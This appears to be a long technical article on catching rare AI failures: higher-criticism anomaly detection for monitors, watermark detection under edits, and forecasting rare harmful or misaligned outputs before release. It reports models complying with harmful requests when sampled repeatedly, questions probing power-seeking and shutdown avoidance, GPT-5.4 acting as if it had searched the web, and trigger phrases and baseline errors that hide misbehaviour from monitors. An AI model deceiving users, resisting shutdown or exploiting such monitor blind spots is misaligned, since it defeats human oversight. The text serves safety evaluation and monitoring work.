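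A company can choose slices better by using its record of changes than by guessing. In a gradual rollout, a randomly chosen share of traffic receives the new version, and the team compares it with the rest. This takes one test per change, and a shift in the mix of customers affects both groups equally. It would also have helped Anthropic in August 2025, when it could not tell which change was behind the complaints. A fault that appears only under an unusual condition, such as after an hour's pause, is still diluted within the group that has the new version, so the team would have to slice that group too.

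### User reports

Users noticed both sets of faults before Anthropic identified them. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August 2025 developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. In its public log of that incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs. In 2026 it again credited people who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

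User reports are useful because bad answers are more likely to draw complaints, so they make up a larger share of complaints than of all traffic. Suppose one good answer in 1,000 draws a complaint, and one misrouted answer in 50 does. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about 14% of complaints concern misrouted answers. An engineer who reads about 20 complaints then has a 95% chance of seeing at least one misrouted answer. The engineer would have to read more than 370 randomly chosen requests to have the same chance.

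The number of complaints is less informative than their content. In the same example, the number rises by only 15%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. Anthropic described the early reports in both incidents as hard to distinguish from such variation. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the number of complaints would quadruple.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, found a pattern in five transcripts that a user had submitted. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number for a payment service, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The user had already set reasoning effort to high, so the lower default did not cause the errors. Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to think at each turn, and suggested turning it off.

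Five transcripts chosen because they were bad cannot show how common a problem is or whether the suspected cause is right. One user in the thread reported a huge improvement with the feature off, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's later account does not list the feature among its three causes. Larger collections of user data can give firmer evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent was doing less research before it edited code. The symptoms closely matched Anthropic's explanation, although that explanation does not confirm every claim in the audit.

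User reports miss a fault when the person affected cannot tell that anything went wrong. InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that people working directly with Claude Code can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in automated pipelines the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later. If misrouted answers drew complaints no more often than good ones, only 0.8% of complaints would concern them, and reading complaints would be no better for finding them than reading requests at random. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, its user may still be satisfied, and the customer whose data it exposed never sees the session.

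## Finding a few anomalous records among a million

Slicing traffic helps when an attribute such as platform or session age separates the affected records from the rest, and user reports help when someone notices the harm. A team with neither can still score every record for how unusual or suspicious it looks, then study the distribution of the scores. A few hundred anomalies among a million records will rarely change the average score noticeably, but they can noticeably increase the number of very high scores, even when no single record is conclusive.

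### The sparse mixture problem

Statisticians call this problem sparse mixture detection. Suppose a monitor scores $n$ records and rescales the scores so that ordinary records follow the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anomalous records follow $N(\mu,1)$, so they score higher on average, but many overlap with ordinary ones. The monitor has to decide between two hypotheses:

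$$H_0:\ \text{every score comes from } N(0,1)$$

$$H_1:\ \text{every score comes from } (1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1)+\varepsilon\,N(\mu,1).$$

The monitor only has to detect whether any records are anomalous, which is easier than identifying them. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, give the example of a bioweapon attack that slightly raises the rate of a symptom in a few unknown districts. Health officials want to detect the attack before any single district looks alarming.

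To study how rare and how weak the anomalies can be, theorists tie both quantities to the number of records:

$$\varepsilon=n^{-\beta},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{2r\log n}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means rarer anomalies, and a larger $r$ means stronger ones. With a million records, $\beta=0.5$ gives 1,000 anomalies, $\beta=0.6$ gives about 251 and $\beta=0.75$ gives about 32.

The difficult cases have $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1 and $r$ below 1. When $\beta$ is above 1/2, there are fewer than $\sqrt n$ anomalies, and the shift they cause in the mean becomes negligible relative to the mean's sampling noise as $n$ grows. When $r$ is below 1, a typical anomaly scores less than $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is roughly the highest score among $n$ ordinary records (about 5.3 for a million records).

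Yuri Ingster showed in the 1990s that a sharp line, the detection boundary, separates the solvable cases from the hopeless ones:

$$r^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

If $r$ is above the boundary, the best test's false alarm and miss probabilities both fall to zero as $n$ grows. If $r$ is below it, the two probabilities add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing. The best test is the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the scores are under each hypothesis. It requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ in advance, which a monitor rarely does.

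The formula follows from counting the scores above a threshold $\sqrt{2q\log n}$. Leaving out factors that change slowly, about $n^{1-q}$ ordinary records exceed the threshold, and that count has a standard deviation of about $n^{(1-q)/2}$. About $n^{1-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$ anomalies exceed it too. Measured in standard deviations, the excess therefore grows as $n$ to the power

$$\frac{1+q}{2}-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2.$$

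This exponent is largest at $q=4r$, where it equals $r-(\beta-\tfrac12)$, so the excess grows without limit whenever $r>\beta-\tfrac12$. If $r$ is above 1/4, $q=4r$ would put the threshold beyond nearly all ordinary scores. The best choice is then $q=1$, which gives the second line of the boundary.

The value $q=4r$ corresponds to a threshold of $2\mu$. Donoho and Jin call this surprising, because anomalies are most common around $\mu$. Above $\mu$, both kinds of record become rarer, but ordinary ones do so much faster.

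### Higher criticism

The best threshold depends on $\mu$, which is unknown, so higher criticism tests many thresholds. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a psychologist who ran 250 tests and reported that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A colleague replied that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

Tukey turned the colleague's reply into a score by comparing the share of significant tests with the share expected by chance, and dividing by the standard error:

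$$\mathrm{HC}_{0.05}=\frac{\sqrt n\,(\text{share significant at 5\%}-0.05)}{\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}}.$$

The psychologist's score is about −0.4. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would show that at least some of the effects tested are real. The psychologist would have needed 20 significant results to reach 2.

Donoho and Jin apply the same idea at every significance level up to some limit, often 50%, and keep the highest score. The monitor first converts each record's score into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary record would score at least as high. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}\le\dots\le p_{(n)}$, and computes

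$$\mathrm{HC}^*=\max_{1\le i\le n/2}\ \frac{\sqrt n\,\big(i/n-p_{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}.$$

If all records are ordinary, about a share $p$ of them should have p-values below $p$. Each term in the formula measures how much the actual share exceeds the expected one. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary, even when $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ are unknown.

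Searching over many levels makes high values of the statistic more common by chance, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than Tukey's 2. The smallest p-values cause most of these high values, since one ordinary record with an unusually high score can make the statistic huge. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, often recommend leaving out p-values below $1/n$. In their simulations with 125,000 records, this lowered the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate from 4.75 to 3.30. For a 0.1% rate, which might suit a monitor that runs every hour, it lowered the threshold from over 30 to about 5.

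### A million records, 251 anomalies

When $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $\beta=0.6$ and $\mu=3$, about 251 records are anomalous, or one in 4,000. They raise the mean score by 0.00075, which is 0.75 standard errors. A one-sided test of the mean with a 5% false alarm rate would detect them only 19% of the time.

Counting the scores above 4 gives a far clearer result. A million ordinary records produce about 32 such scores, with a standard deviation of 5.6. About 16% of the anomalies also exceed 4, which adds about 40 scores, an excess of about seven standard deviations. With a threshold of 3, the excess would be only 3.4 standard deviations, because half of the anomalies exceed 3 but so do about 1,350 ordinary records.

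The mean would need about 88 million records to show an equally clear shift. For a given threshold, the tail count also follows the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rule, but it needs far fewer records for the same share of anomalies. Much of the apparent shortage of data therefore comes from a poor choice of statistic. Averaging gives all million scores equal weight, although those near zero contain almost no evidence about the anomalies.

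An engineer can also use the tail count to choose which records to read. About 40 of the 71 records above 4 would be anomalous, compared with one in 4,000 records chosen at random.

The largest score is an even simpler statistic, and it also works well here. The largest score among a million ordinary records exceeds 5.32 only 5% of the time, compared with about 93% of the time when these anomalies are present. It is less useful when anomalies are more numerous but weaker. The table below gives the chance that the mean and the largest score each raise an alarm, both at a 5% false alarm rate.

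| Anomalies among a million records | Mean raises an alarm | Largest score raises an alarm | Excess of high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251, with $\mu=3$ | 19% | 93% | 7.1 standard deviations (above 4) |
| 1,000, with $\mu=2$ | 64% | 39% | 4.4 standard deviations (above 3.5) |
| 251, with $\mu=1.8$ | 12% | 10% | 0.7 standard deviations (above 3.6) |

With 1,000 anomalies at $\mu=2$, higher criticism would raise an alarm at least 80% of the time, more often than the mean or the largest score would. Donoho and Jin simulated this case 100 times and found that the higher criticism scores for datasets with anomalies were well separated from the scores for datasets without them.

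In theory, the largest score works when $r$ exceeds $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$. This matches the best possible boundary when anomalies are very rare, with $\beta$ above 3/4, but below that the largest score requires a larger $r$ than the best methods do. At $\beta=0.6$, it requires an $r$ of 0.135, while higher criticism requires 0.1. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to select findings from many tests while limiting the share that are false, has the same boundary as the largest score and suits anomalies that are rare but individually strong.

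Other familiar statistics do worse. Fisher's method sums the logarithms of all the p-values and, like other sums, fails when $\beta$ is above 1/2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks at the whole distribution, but Arias-Castro and Wang (2013) explain in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* that events near the median dominate its statistic, because the observed shares fluctuate most there. With 251 anomalies at $\mu=3$, the expected gap between the two distributions is at most 0.0002, but a 5% test on a million records requires a gap of about 0.0014. Higher criticism divides each gap by its own standard error, so it can detect a small gap far out in the tail.

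### How slowly the theory takes hold

The detection boundary describes what happens as $n$ goes to infinity, and a million records can be far too few for it to apply. If the 251 anomalies have $\mu=1.8$, then $r$ is 0.117, above the boundary of 0.1, so reliable detection is possible once $n$ is large enough. But with a million records, about 159 ordinary ones exceed the threshold of $2\mu=3.6$, with a standard deviation of 12.6, and the anomalies add about nine. This excess is 0.7 standard deviations, and no other threshold gives more than about 0.8.

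With $r$ and $\beta$ held at these values, the excess would reach four standard deviations only when $n$ passed $10^{59}$. Donoho and Jin give a similar warning for $\beta=0.5$ and $r=0.05$, which is also above the boundary. They calculate an expected signal of 1.64 standard deviations at a million records and 2.29 at ten billion, which is still below the roughly 2.50 that higher criticism reaches by chance at that size.

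A real monitor can do better than these figures suggest. In the theory, anomalies become rarer as $n$ grows, but a production fault may keep affecting the same share of records with the same strength. In that case the excess grows as $\sqrt n$ and would reach four standard deviations at about 26 million records. A team should therefore calculate the expected excess for its own traffic volume rather than rely on the boundary formula.

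### Other kinds of anomaly

Real scores are seldom exactly normal, and real anomalies vary in strength. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derive the boundary for a wide range of ordinary and anomalous distributions. It depends on the likelihood ratio at extreme scores, meaning how much more probable those scores are for an anomalous record than for an ordinary one. They also prove that higher criticism remains optimal for many kinds of anomaly when the baseline is normal and known.

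When the strength of the anomalies varies within a fixed range, the strongest ones alone determine the boundary, but their share matters in a finite sample. If half of the 251 anomalies had $\mu=3$ and the other half $\mu=1.5$, the excess above 4 would fall from 7.1 to about 3.7 standard deviations.

Anomalies can be detectable even when they don't change the mean. Suppose the 251 anomalous scores average zero but have a standard deviation of 3, so some are unusually high and others unusually low. The number of scores beyond 4 in either direction would rise from about 63 to about 109, an excess of nearly six standard deviations in that count. An agent would fit this pattern if some of its replies became much too long and others much too short.

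Cai and Wu's theory also covers the unmistakable instance, a value that ordinary records never produce, for which a single occurrence is enough.

Many monitors record several measures for each interaction, and combining them into one score can lose the signal. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) extends the theory to such data and examines a form of higher criticism that uses the likelihood ratio of each whole record. The test doesn't require knowing how rare the anomalies are, but it generally requires knowing what they look like, and a team looking for an unknown fault doesn't know that.

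A team can also apply higher criticism to categories instead of individual records. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (2020) uses it to compare two tables of counts, such as how often each word occurs in two collections of text, when only a few categories differ and it isn't known in advance which ones. A drift monitor could compare counts of tool calls or error types in its reference and rolling windows the same way. The population stability index adds up the differences over all categories, so noise from the unchanged ones can hide a change in a few.

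### Scores, baselines and dependence

Higher criticism, like any tail statistic, can detect anomalous behavior only if that behavior changes at least one of the scores being tested. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, a score for unusual wording may stay the same, but a score for how rarely the agent writes to that address is more likely to rise.

The monitor also needs an accurate baseline, especially in the tail. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1.05 but the monitor's baseline uses 1, about 70 ordinary records in a million will score above 4, almost exactly the count that 251 real anomalies would produce. A 5% error in one parameter can therefore cause a false alarm of seven standard deviations.

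Estimating the tail directly from past records avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it requires many records. A reference window of 10,000 ordinary records has only about a 27% chance of containing any score above 4. A window of a million contains about 32 such scores. Allowing for the noise in that count reduces the excess in the example from 7.1 to 5.0 standard deviations.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the p-value. Donoho and Jin used higher criticism to look for differences in the activity of 3,571 genes between two types of leukemia, and obtained a score of 6.1. The p-value was about 0.00005 under a normal baseline and about 0.01 under a baseline built by shuffling the real data. Both are significant at the 5% level, but a monitor with a strict false alarm limit would raise an alarm only under the normal baseline.

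Arias-Castro and Wang propose a test for a baseline that is unknown but symmetric around zero. It sorts the scores by their distance from zero and checks whether too many of the most extreme ones are positive. In the example with $\mu=3$, about 71 scores would lie above 4 and 32 below −4, a difference of 3.9 standard deviations. The signal is weaker than with a known baseline but still visible. The test would not work on a score that is naturally skewed, as reply length and response time often are.

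Finally, the records should be roughly independent. If ordinary records come in sessions of ten and all ten have the same score, high scores arrive in batches. The standard deviation of the count above 4 then rises from 5.6 to about 18, and the excess in the example falls to 2.2 standard deviations. A monitor can reduce the problem by scoring whole sessions. Donoho and Jin report that strong correlation can make ordinary higher criticism unsatisfactory, but a team that knows the correlations can transform the scores first and sometimes benefit from the correlation.

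### Edited text and watermarks

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) use these methods to look for a few human-written sentences in an article that ChatGPT mostly wrote. They score each sentence by its log-perplexity, which measures how improbable its words are under a second language model. Human sentences tend to score higher. Kashtan and Kipnis convert each score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of ChatGPT sentences of the same length, then combine the p-values with higher criticism.

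The method had some power to detect edits when as few as 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article came from people. In a test on longer articles, it was more accurate than both the smallest p-value and a classifier trained on embeddings of whole articles. It also lists the sentences that contributed most to the alarm, so a person can check them.

Kashtan and Kipnis also had a person edit 18 ChatGPT biographies, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. The higher criticism score rose in every case. At a 5% significance level, with the small model Phi-2 doing the scoring, the test flagged 12 of the edited articles and 3 of the originals. With the older GPT-2, it flagged 6 of the edited articles and none of the originals. About one false alarm was expected, so three could be bad luck or could mean that the baseline was slightly wrong. For many sentence lengths, Kashtan and Kipnis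 had only about 100 ChatGPT sentences for comparison, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.01.

A watermark gives the monitor a much better baseline. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) studies a scheme in which a secret key assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible next token, and the model favors tokens with high numbers. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers. In text that people wrote without the key, the tokens' numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the baseline is known. When someone edits watermarked text, the changed tokens lose the signal, leaving a mixture of marked and unmarked tokens.

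The usual detectors add up a score over all the tokens. In one experiment on 400-token texts, replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms reduced the detection rate from 87.8% to 64.7% at a 1% false alarm rate. Replacing the 5% of tokens that had the strongest signal reduced it to 30.2%.

Li and colleagues prove that adding up scores is not the best approach. Suppose that in a text of $n$ tokens, the share of marked tokens falls as $n^{-p}$ and the unpredictability of each token, which lets the watermark influence the choice of token, falls as $n^{-q}$. Detectors based on sums work only when $q+p<\tfrac12$. A family of tests that includes a version of higher criticism works whenever $q+2p<1$, and beyond that line no test works. At $q=0.4$, sums work for $p$ up to 0.1 and the better tests for $p$ up to 0.3. In a text of 10,000 tokens, those limits mean that at least about 40% of tokens must be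 marked for sums to work, and about 6% for the better tests. These figures are only a rough guide, since this boundary is asymptotic too.

In experiments with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the gain was largest when the model's text was very predictable. On unedited 400-token texts at the lowest randomness setting, the usual detectors missed about 60% of watermarked texts, and the best of the new tests missed about 30%. At a higher setting, where each token had a stronger signal, one of the usual detectors did slightly better on edited text. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) evaluated eight tests that compare whole distributions. They used three watermarking schemes and three open models, and found that the tests can improve both detection and resistance to edits. For another scheme, *Debiasing Watermarks for Large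 Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) proves that higher criticism matches the likelihood ratio test in large samples.

Most monitors have no secret key or obvious score. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a score by comparing the current data with a reference sample free of anomalies. The method places a handful of bell-shaped functions in embedding space and moves them toward regions where the current data are over- or underrepresented. To estimate how large a difference chance would produce, it repeats the procedure on samples drawn from the reference. Grosso and colleagues report that a few such functions can find significant anomalies in spaces with thousands of dimensions, and one of their applications is checking generative models.

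## Forecasting rare model behaviors from a small test

Higher criticism can detect a rare behavior only once it has appeared in the records. Before releasing a model, a developer would like to know from a test of perhaps 1,000 queries whether the behavior will appear when users send millions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast this that can work even when no answer in the test shows the behavior.

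### Elicitation probabilities

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can refuse a query most of the time but occasionally give a harmful answer. A query's elicitation probability, $p$, is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior being studied.

A pass rate discards most of this information. If a tester samples one answer per query, a query with a $p$ of one in 1,000 will almost certainly pass, and so will one with a $p$ of one in a billion, though the first is a million times riskier.

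In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

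Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk for a deployment of $n$ queries. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among them. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, so it counts only queries that produce the behavior routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

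$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance that a rare behavior appears at least once can be high even if each query is fairly safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

### The Gumbel-tail fit

The riskiest queries usually account for much of the risk, so the forecast concerns the upper tail of the elicitation probabilities. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a direct estimate of $Q_p(100)$ and a rough one of $Q_p(1{,}000)$, but estimating $Q_p(100{,}000)$ requires extrapolation.

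The first step is to convert each elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

The score is about −2.6 when $p$ is one in a million, −1.5 when it is one in 100 and 0.4 when it is one half. The score therefore spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero.

The second step fits a line. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these values approach one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of queries that score above $\psi$, is nearly a straight line far out in the tail:

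$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

with $a$ negative. Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ by least squares from the ten highest scores in the test.

The third step extends the line. Setting $S=1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and reversing the transformation turns it back into a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies $-\log Q_p$ by the same factor, which is below 1. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares extrapolating from this pattern to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold the deeper water is.

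For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is about one in 3,000, the tenth highest is about one in 22,000, and the eight in between lie on the same line. The fit gives $a\approx-10.3$ and $b\approx-28.4$, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p$ by 0.8.

| Number of queries $n$ | $-\log Q_p(n)$ | Score $Q_\psi(n)$ | Elicitation probability $Q_p(n)$ |
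|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 10.0 | −2.30 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 8.0 | −2.08 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.4 | −1.86 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | −1.63 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the query most likely to produce the behavior would do so about once in 170 answers. About one query in 300,000 would have more than a 1% chance of producing it. If the model answered each of the 100,000 queries once, there would be a 17% chance that at least one of the riskiest 1,000 produced the behavior.

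A pass-or-fail test of the same 1,000 queries would have had less than a 5% chance of finding any failure. If all 1,000 answers passed, the rule of three would imply only that the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which allows up to 300 failures in 100,000 answers.

The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which depends on only ten points. If the factor were 0.75 instead of 0.8, the forecast would rise from 0.6% to 1.1% for 100,000 queries and from 12% to 24% for a billion queries.

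Jones and colleagues also base their choice of the Gumbel type partly on an analogy between drawing more queries and using more compute in training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of compute rises. The case for the method therefore depends mostly on how well its forecasts match real data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 topics about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safeguards write 100,000 queries on each. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

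For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each test set. They call this baseline log-normal because it makes $-\log p$ log-normal. Ordinary queries largely determine its shape, so its forecast of the tail depends on average behavior. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
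| Behavior frequency, from 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behavior frequency, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, but the errors were very uneven. It was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method did better when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, with 86% of the misuse forecasts within a factor of ten.

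The direction of the errors also matters because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal baseline did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate it.

In a second set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The queries varied only in the system prompt, which gave the model a job and a personality. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the model favor the misaligned answer. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. Jones and colleagues caution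 that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, rather than sampling answers and judging them. This takes a single pass through the model but does not count harmful answers that are worded differently. They also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

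Sampling takes a lot of compute, however. A test with 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries generates as many answers as a deployment of 100,000 queries. With only 100 answers per query, it also gives poor estimates of elicitation probabilities much below one in 100.

### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They then sample $k$ answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

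$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models assign to an answer, and $h$ is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe model than under the original counts as one thousandth of a failure.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. The method judges the whole answer instead of using a fixed sentence, but it requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

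Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could also study how wording affects risk. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A test set with only one wording of each request can therefore miss much of the risk.

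They then used a random 30% of the rewrites to forecast worst-query risk, and the forecasts closely matched the results in the other 70%. This was easier than the task Jones and colleagues set, because the unseen rewrites were of the same requests and were little more than twice as numerous as the tested ones.

Other methods avoid building an unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They periodically shift sampling toward partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare behavior, based on the model's internal activations.

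In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare answers. Their method repeatedly cuts an answer at some point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version in a way that favors unusual answers. It then corrects the estimated probabilities for this bias. They used it to estimate how often a very small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. They suggest using detailed estimates from a few prompts as input to an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues.

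A tester without access to the model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare behavior by searching in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, vary them and repeat. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If one tenth pass each time, six stages give an estimate of one in a million. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of extremely long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

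Concentrating tests on failure-prone inputs also helps compare reliable models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this approach and estimates that the failure rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy can differ by a factor of up to 2.4.

Users can also try the same query repeatedly, which can change which attack is more effective. Suppose one attack always works on 1% of queries and never on the rest, while another has a 0.5% chance of working on each attempt at any query. The first succeeds twice as often with one attempt per query, but after 1,000 attempts per query it still succeeds on only 1% of queries, while the second succeeds on over 99%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports such reversals among real attacks.

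*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) forecasts success over many attempts by fitting a beta distribution to the success probabilities of all the queries, and draws more samples for the queries with the fewest successes. Its forecasts were closer to the measured rates than those from straight-line fits, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. One reason the paper gives is that the points on such a line come from the same samples and so are not independent. The same criticism partly applies to the Gumbel-tail fit, because ten ranked scores from one test set are not independent either.

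### Queries missing from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did not test what happens when users find new applications for a model or attackers adapt to it. Their deployments were also at most about 1,000 times larger than their tests, whereas a deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000.

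To make test queries more realistic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply and count the failures (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Across three GPT-5-series releases, most forecast rates were within a factor of five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, but it usually did better for behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

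Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and fewer to changes in what users asked.

Counting failures directly still misses those that are too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the resulting bias, as in importance sampling. A developer could also measure elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolate from the highest ones.

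Extrapolation works only if risk rises smoothly from the test queries into the tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) uses a more flexible formula with a parameter for the shape of the tail. A straight-line extrapolation will eventually underestimate the risk if the scores have a heavier tail than the Gumbel type, and will overestimate it if the scores have an upper limit. Before the estimate is trusted, the paper recommends checking how well the curve fits and whether the estimate changes with the tail cutoff.

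This forecast can fail when a specific trigger causes the misbehavior. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model misbehave every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, and the ten highest scores would then be the same as if the trigger did not exist. In the earlier example, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries would still be 0.6%, but there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them contained the phrase and made the model misbehave.

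*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that no forecast can succeed if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. It proposes fine-tuning a model so that its worst scores become easier to forecast. During training, the method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and measures the forecast's error. This method would also fail for a kind of input that is missing from both the test and the training data.

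In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) try to estimate a rare output's probability without finding an input that causes it. They fit a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, then calculate how much of that distribution falls in the region where the model would produce the output.

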